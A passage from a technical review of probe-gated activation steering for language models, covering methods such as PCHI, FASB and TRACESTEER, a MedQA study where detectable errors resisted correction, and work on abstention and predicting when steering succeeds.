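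Their method, Probe-Conditioned Head Intervention (PCHI), acts after the model has written its answer. Six tokens of fixed text separate the answer from the verdict. At one or more of these tokens, a probe in a middle layer estimates the probability p that a confident answer is wrong. In the next four layers, PCHI then multiplies the output of each attention head by

1 + (g − 1)s

where g is a number learned for that head, and s equals p if p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With g = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the head keeps 36% of its output. At p = 0.4, nothing changes. Training pushes the verdict towards "no" on wrong answers and penalises any loss of more than 30% in the logit lead of "yes" on right ones. It also keeps g close to 1 for heads that don't matter.

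The table shows how often the verdict changed from "yes" to "no" on about 5,000 test problems. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Model and tokens where PCHI acts | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Right answers changed to "no" | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | – | – | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, last token before the verdict | 82.2% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
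| Qwen3-4B, the five tokens before that | 63.3% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemma3-4B, none | – | – | 26.3% |
| Gemma3-4B, last token before the verdict | 52.5% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemma3-4B, the five tokens before that | 9.5% | 0.7% | 23.6% |

The 82.2% and the 5.1% appear together in the paper's abstract but come from different settings. For Gemma, acting on the five earlier tokens worked better when Li and colleagues also stopped those tokens from attending to anything before them except the answer. With that restriction, PCHI changed the verdict on 40.4% of the wrong answers and 6.1% of the right ones.

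PCHI acts after the answer is finished, so it changes the warning attached to the answer but not the accuracy. The warning can still be useful. Suppose Qwen marks 1,000 answers as confident and 750 of them are right, which is roughly what its calibration error implies. Acting on the last token would withdraw the "yes" from about 206 wrong answers and 81 right ones. About 94% of the answers still marked "yes" would be right, up from 75%. Someone could then check the others or send them to a stronger model.

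Li and colleagues also tried fixed steering, which changed the verdict on only 0.1% of Qwen's confident wrong answers and 0.5% of Gemma's. This is a weak baseline because they rescaled the direction to length 1 and tried strengths only up to 8, which were probably too small to have much effect.

Two other comparisons are missing. One would rescale the heads on every answer, to show how much of the selectivity comes from the gate and how much from the learned values of g. The other would print "no" whenever the probe's estimate exceeds 0.5. If that worked as well, the intervention on the heads would be unnecessary.

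### Going back to before the error

Probes can also judge an answer while the model is still writing it. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, found that questions alone gave their probe little to go on, since most of its truthfulness estimates fell between 0.3 and 0.5. Their method, flexible activation steering with backtracking (FASB), therefore reads the answer as well:

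1. Cheng and colleagues train a probe for each attention head on labelled questions and answers, then keep the 24 heads with the most accurate probes. Each probe's weights double as the steering direction for its head.
2. After every token, FASB averages these probes' estimates that the text so far is untruthful. This average is p.
3. If p exceeds a threshold β, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again, with a steering strength of pα from that point on.

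With α = 60 and β = 0.4, for example, a p of 0.7 gives a strength of 42, and a p of 0.3 gives a strength of 0. Backtracking avoids the delay that made the entropy gate less effective for image descriptions.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA. The score for written answers is the share judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative.

| Method | Written answers | Multiple choice |
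|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| Fixed strength on every answer | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| FASB | 80.6% | 48.7% |
| FASB, same strength whenever the gate opens | 82.1% | 43.0% |
| FASB, decision based on the question alone | 72.6% | 41.9% |
| FASB without backtracking | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Without backtracking, written answers were worse than with no steering. Steering that starts in the middle of a false statement apparently does more harm than good. The gate itself seems to help, but setting the strength by p improved the multiple-choice score and slightly lowered the written-answer score. FASB's written answers were no more truthful than those with fixed strength (93.9% against 94.5%). Its advantage on written answers came from being informative more often (85.8% against 80.6%). The fixed-strength figures come from an earlier method, inference-time intervention, so differences other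 than the gate may contribute.

Part of the improvement on multiple-choice tests could come from probes that have learned to recognise true options, rather than from a more truthful model. The probes read each answer option, so FASB may steer the false options and leave the true ones alone. This might explain the large gains on two tests of everyday reasoning with two options per question, where accuracy rose from 64% to 90% and from 60% to 94%. On MMLU, FASB scored 62.4%, slightly below two fixed methods.

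### A strength learned from entropy and timing

TRACESTEER keeps entropy as a signal but learns how to use it from labelled answers. It applies to diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps. At each step, the model predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and masks the rest again.

TRACESTEER computes a new steering direction at each step from the current activations and the model's previous draft. A small neural network f then sets the strength:

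γ = sigmoid(f(t, H))

Here t is the step, and H is the average entropy over the tokens that were still masked at the previous step. The network learns from correct answers, so nobody has to decide in advance whether high entropy should mean more steering or less. In the paper's example, the strength fluctuates but falls overall as the model fills in the answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained the method on 572 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 122. The share of truthful written answers rose from 49.2% to 57.4% with LLaDA-8B and from 49.2% to 58.2% with Dream-7B. When they replaced the learned strength with a constant, the shares fell to 45.9% and 47.6%, below the unsteered models. The learned strength therefore produced 14 more truthful answers than the constant on LLaDA-8B and 13 more on Dream-7B, which is enough to suggest that varying the strength helps. But they don't report the constant's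 value, and they didn't test a strength that depends only on the step. A schedule that starts strong and fades might do as well without using entropy.

This also doesn't fully answer the objection about confident errors, because two drafts at the same step with the same entropy get the same strength, even if one repeats a myth and the other is right. Only the learned direction can make the intervention differ between them.

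### The cost of labels and the risk of new data

All four methods need labelled examples. MERA used about 3,000 per task for its probes as well as its calibration questions. FASB had about 2,500, though a fifth of them were enough to beat the unsteered model. PCHI learned from 5,000 mathematics problems, which a program can mark. In specialised fields, experts may have to check each answer. The main limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is TRACESTEER's dependence on such labels.

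Labels also have other uses. Three thousand labelled text messages are enough to train an ordinary spam filter, and a developer could also fine-tune the language model on them. None of the four papers compares its method with these alternatives, although training did better than the entropy gate for service chatbots.

Entropy still needs some labels, though fewer, because developers must recalibrate the threshold for each new domain, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* advises. Recalibrating means choosing one number rather than training thousands of weights, but it is worthwhile only where entropy carries some information about errors. On TruthfulQA, Obule found that entropy's AUC was close to chance.

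A probe can also do worse on new data. In tests by Tan and colleagues, moving a probe to the other dataset lowered its AUC by 0.02 on errors that varied between samples and by 0.06 on errors that the model repeated every time, which are the errors for which a probe is most needed.

Adding a second probe on another model's activations for the same answer raised the AUC on repeated errors in the new dataset from 0.75 to 0.83. This works because models tend to make different confident errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the confident errors that Qwen2.5-14B made. But the second model has to process every answer, which would take a lot of compute for a gate that acts at each token.

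Some probes do transfer to new datasets. With probes and directions from TruthfulQA, FASB raised the multiple-choice score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 49.5% to 59.3% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 67.6% on TriviaQA. Fixed-strength steering reached 56.5% and 66.5%, so most of the gain came from the steering direction, which also worked on the new questions. Both datasets are similar to TruthfulQA, since they also consist of multiple-choice questions about facts.

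The gate cannot detect when its probe fails. MERA calibrates its threshold once, before use, and would keep steering if the questions later changed. A developer could repeat the calibration with fresh labels, or close the gate on inputs too far from the probe's training examples. Neither would help if the steering direction were poor, as with the medical questions in the next section, where gates based on error probes brought no benefit.

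## Medical questions: when no gate can rescue the direction

If a steering direction damages as many answers as it corrects, and there is no way to predict which answers it will damage and which it will correct, no gate will produce a gain. This seems to have happened in a study of Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The study focused on errors that should be among the easiest to correct, because the model usually gets the same questions right. A probe could detect these errors to some extent, but steering did not reliably correct them, with or without a gate.

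### Errors the model usually avoids

The model answered each question ten times, with step-by-step reasoning and random sampling. If at least six of the ten answers were right, the study classed any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens as "overthinking". The name is misleading, because more than 99% of the other wrong answers were also that long. In practice, an overthinking error is a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. A second language model sorted the remaining errors into wrong medical facts and faulty logic.

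A linear probe on the activations at the last token of each answer distinguished overthinking from the other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The sample had 2,000 errors of each of three types, so always guessing "not overthinking" would have scored 66.7%. The study reports its figure as balanced accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%, but its p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶ matches a comparison of ordinary accuracy with 66.7% on 6,000 errors. A gate has to distinguish overthinking from right answers, and a second probe did that with 81.5% accuracy.

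Both probes were run on finished answers. A probe for overthinking run at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, scored only 54.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The signal therefore develops during the reasoning. It may become clear only once the model has settled on an answer, and Zur and colleagues found that steering has little effect by then.

### Steering without a gate

The study computed a difference-of-means direction for each type of error and averaged the three to get a shared direction. It also used the probes' weights as directions, steered at several layers at once, and took directions from the end of the prompt. It tested 29 configurations on Llama and nine more on Qwen2.5-7B, most of them on all 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy.

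The table shows some of these results, followed by two interventions of other kinds. The counts in the first five rows are calculated from the published rates.

| Intervention | Corrections | Damages | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | 125 | 279 | −12.1 |
| Direction for the detected type of error | 142 | 144 | −0.2 |
| The same, at three layers | 165 | 163 | +0.2 |
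| Direction from the end of the prompt | 155 | 135 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direction for the detected type | 91 | 92 | −0.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 | −3.6 |
| Learned non-linear change | 140 | 104 | +2.8 |

The largest gain among the 29 attempts was 1.8 points (95% interval −0.8 to +4.4), which chance could easily have produced. It came from a variant, not shown in the table, that targeted errors of medical fact. A single run can't rule out a small benefit, since the 95% interval for the second row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. But a useful direction should have shown up in at least one of the 29 attempts.

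Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers when the study reran three conditions and kept the full text. With the shared and overthinking directions, it turned right answers wrong 2 to 3.6 times as often as it turned wrong answers right. Between 33% and 52% of the answers fell on a single option, so part of the effect of steering was to make the model favor one letter.

Some of the corrections and damages would probably have happened without steering. The model sampled its answers with a little randomness, and its unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% across runs. Comparing two unsteered runs would show how many answers change by chance, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

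The pattern was similar on 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, where the directions for each type of error changed nothing and the shared direction lowered the score by 7 points. Both models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may make fewer errors of this kind and may respond differently to steering.

### Gates that limited the damage

Some variants steered only when the detected type of error passed a threshold. The study gives no separate results for them, though it reports that every setting it left out of the main table had an effect near zero.

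A second test, on 300 questions, used a gate at every token. A probe estimated the probability that the answer would be right, and the gate turned on steering when that probability was low.

| Method | Corrections | Damages | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 39 | 63 | −8.0 |
| Steer below a probability of 0.5 | 37 | 46 | −3.0 |
| Steer below a probability of 0.3 | 35 | 31 | +1.3 |
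| Strength scaled by the probe | 45 | 37 | +2.7 |
| Steer below 0.5, along the probe's direction | 38 | 37 | +0.3 |

None of the gated results differed significantly from the unsteered baseline (all p-values were above 0.3), so the model did about as well with no steering. The gates compared well only with fixed-strength steering. Relative to that, the gate with a threshold of 0.3 lost 4 corrections but avoided 32 damages. The study also has no matched control for the reduced amount of steering.

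The probe was poorly suited to the job. It was trained on the last tokens of finished answers, and it nearly always predicted failure on tokens in the middle of the reasoning. The gate opened on more than 93% of tokens at a threshold of 0.5, although the model got 60% of the questions right. Even at a threshold of 0.3, it opened on 61% of tokens.

This test was too small to rule out a modest gain. About 80 answers changed under each gate, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 questions, or 3 points. The soft gate's gain of 2.7 points could be luck or a real improvement.

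Better evidence against the gate comes from comparing the probe's confidence with the effect of steering on each question. The correlation was −0.002 (p = 0.97). Even a random direction should produce some correlation if the probe detects errors, because steering can only damage right answers and correct wrong ones. The probe apparently couldn't tell right from wrong among the answers that steering changed. (The two figures imply a sample of a few hundred questions, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.)

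Changing the timing didn't help either. Steering only the first half of the tokens lowered accuracy by 11 points, and steering only the second half lowered it by 7, the same as steering throughout. MERA's calibration step would almost certainly have rejected these directions and left the model unsteered.

### Why a detectable error may resist correction

The study's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with the computation behind right answers. To measure the overlap, it removes the part of a direction v that lies along the shared direction s, where s has length 1:

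specificity = |v − (v · s)s|² / |v|²

For overthinking, the specificity is 0.119 in Llama and 0.152 in Qwen. The Llama value corresponds to an angle of only about 20 degrees between v and s. This small angle may be why it is hard to steer against overthinking without side effects, but it doesn't explain why the directions for each type of error did so much less harm than the shared one.

The score measures overlap with the directions for other errors, not with any computation. The evidence about computation is that removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points.

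But this result could also mean that the direction is itself part of the computation that produces right answers. A more precise intervention might separate the two and correct errors without harm if they merely overlap, but not if the direction is part of the computation. The study acknowledges that its data don't show which explanation is correct.

The learned non-linear change is weak evidence for overlap. It uses a small network to calculate a different shift for each activation. The network was trained to move overthinking activations towards the average for right answers while avoiding large changes to activations from right answers. It corrected 140 answers and damaged 104, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Steered accuracy was 69.7%, above the usual range for unsteered runs, but the gain needs repeating because one unsteered run with slightly different text encoding reached 68.9%.

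The study checked its steering code by using it to change how often the model refused requests. On 50 borderline requests, the model refused 4 without steering, up to 9 with steering towards refusal, and between 3 and 5 with steering away from it. The effect is small but in the right direction, so a broken implementation is unlikely to explain the failures on MedQA.

The refusal direction had a specificity of 0.999, and the study suggests that high specificity may be a sign that a direction will work. But the shared direction was an average of only the three error directions, so almost any unrelated direction would score close to 1, including a random one that steers nothing useful.

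A good detector can also be a poor steering direction for a simpler reason. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within each group. When λ is small, w favours dimensions in which each group varies little. When λ is very large, w is simply the difference of means.

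Suppose two groups differ by 2 in one dimension, where the variance is 4, and by 1 in another, where the variance is 0.25. With λ = 0, the weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4. The detector gives the second dimension eight times the weight of the first, although the groups differ twice as much in the first.

In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the directions that best detected truthful answers had AUCs of at least 0.96. When used for steering, they had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means, compared at strengths where both disturbed unrelated text equally. This can explain why a probe's weights may steer badly, but it doesn't explain the failures on MedQA, because the difference of means failed there too.

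### The same gap in other tasks

The gap between detecting and correcting errors also appears outside exam questions. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to pick out patients who needed urgent care. The model recognised 65 of the 144 urgent cases, while a probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

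The best of four interventions steered along the difference between recognised and missed cases. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and damaged 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and damaged 5, no better than a random direction. These counts cover only urgent cases, so they don't show how many false alarms the steering caused among harmless ones.

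The gap is probably smaller than it looks. A better method of reading the model's replies raised the measured share of urgent cases the model recognised from 45% to 73%. The way the cases were written may also have inflated the probe's score. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only told these two sources apart would separate urgent from harmless cases with an AUC of about 0.83.

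*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) similarly found that, in six diffusion models that write code, probes could read information about correctness but steering gave no dependable gain. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used probes to trigger other kinds of correction in multi-step arithmetic. Asking the model again, or replacing an earlier value, broke right answers about as often as it corrected wrong ones. Generating alternative continuations and picking one did better, correcting 4 wrong answers and breaking no right ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

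### Abstaining and voting

A signal that can't guide a correction may still show which answers to distrust. On MedQA, a probe for correctness had an AUC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for entropy. Withholding the least reliable 40% of answers raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

Because the probe is weak, many of the withheld answers were right (roughly 298 of about 509). Abstention is therefore useful mainly if a doctor or a stronger model can answer those questions instead. Basu and colleagues likewise suggest using their probe to flag cases for human review.

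Voting, or taking the most common of ten sampled answers, needs no probe. It raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%, but took ten times as much computation. This overall gain on the test questions is better evidence for voting than the share of overthinking errors it corrects. A vote over the ten answers used to label overthinking corrects every such error by definition, because at least six of those answers are right. At least one of the ten answers was right on 94.2% of questions, so a better way of choosing among them could raise accuracy further.

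The probe could also choose among the samples. With three samples, it scored 70.6% and voting scored 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. With ten, voting was ahead by 2 points. Both methods did much better than asking the model to criticise and revise its answer, which lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

Steering itself can make a model abstain, and a gate helps when steering is used this way. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models about obscure facts and steered them towards "I don't know". They called an error uncertain if none of six answers was right and the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of five further samples. Their gate applied steering only when a probe flagged the model as unlikely to answer correctly.

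The table shows the rise in abstention on uncertain errors, in percentage points. The middle column is a matched control, in which the steering strength was reduced on every question until as many right answers were lost as with the gate.

| Model | Every question, full strength | Every question, matched cost | Probe gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 12 | 25 |
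| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 15 | 17 |

The probe gate did better than its control in all three models, but the difference was clear only in Qwen. An entropy gate outperformed the probe gate by the study's preset test in Llama but not in the other two models. Even full-strength steering raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors, which are wrong answers the model repeated in at least four of five samples.

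Unlike the MedQA directions, this direction was useful on its own. Turning an uncertain error into an abstention doesn't require the model to find the right answer. When the model could produce the right answer, meaning that at least one of five samples contained it, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering produced it in only 3% to 11% of cases, about as often as a random direction did.

### Signs that steering will work

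A gate might work better if it used the expected effect of steering instead of the chance of an error. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) used signals inside Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to try to predict how well steering would work. They steered short texts towards nine concepts, such as London or anger, and had other language models score the results for the concept and for coherence.

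One signal is the average branching factor over T tokens:

B = (1/T) Σₜ exp(Hₜ)

where Hₜ is the entropy at token t. If the model is choosing evenly between two tokens, exp(H) is 2, so B is roughly the number of words the model is still considering. A fall in B can mean that steering has forced the text into repetition, while a rise can mean either a useful change or mere confusion.

The second signal helps separate those two cases. It measures whether steering shifts the model's word probabilities toward those the steering direction favours. In one pair of runs with similar branching factors, the run with a clear shift scored 0.22 and the other scored 0.11.

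A regression on these signals and the steering strength explained 47% or 54% of the variation in scores, depending on the judge. It is unclear how much the strength alone would have explained. The signals also came from all 30 tokens of each text, so this test shows that they can be used to assess finished text, but it doesn't show that they can open a gate in time.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the prediction earlier, from the first six tokens. They labelled 1.4 million steered texts as under-steered, successful or over-steered, then trained a classifier on activations from those tokens, with and without steering. For difference-of-means steering towards concepts absent from the classifier's training data, its average F1 score over the three outcomes was about 0.72. The classifier recognised over-steering best and often mistook success for under-steering.

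This classifier can choose a strength for each prompt. Trying its 20 most promising strengths in turn found a successful one almost as often (98%) as trying all 45, while generating only 11% as many tokens. But that search used a judge to check each finished text, and for medical questions the judge would have to identify correct answers. The three models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the concepts concerned style and content, not correctness.

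*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes using the logit lens before any steering to check how often a middle layer already favours the right next word. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the best layer's score on this check had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. A trained probe's accuracy didn't predict where steering would work, because it was over 93% at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. The correlation for the logit lens is partly due to concepts that scored zero and couldn't be steered. Without the lowest-scoring concepts, it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

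The MedQA study adapted this check and found that the words closest to the overthinking direction were unrelated fragments such as "Knight" and "hra". This agrees with the failure of steering. The study also reports an accuracy score of 58.6%, but it computed this by splitting the activations along the overthinking direction, without using the model's vocabulary, so the score is not Billa's measure.
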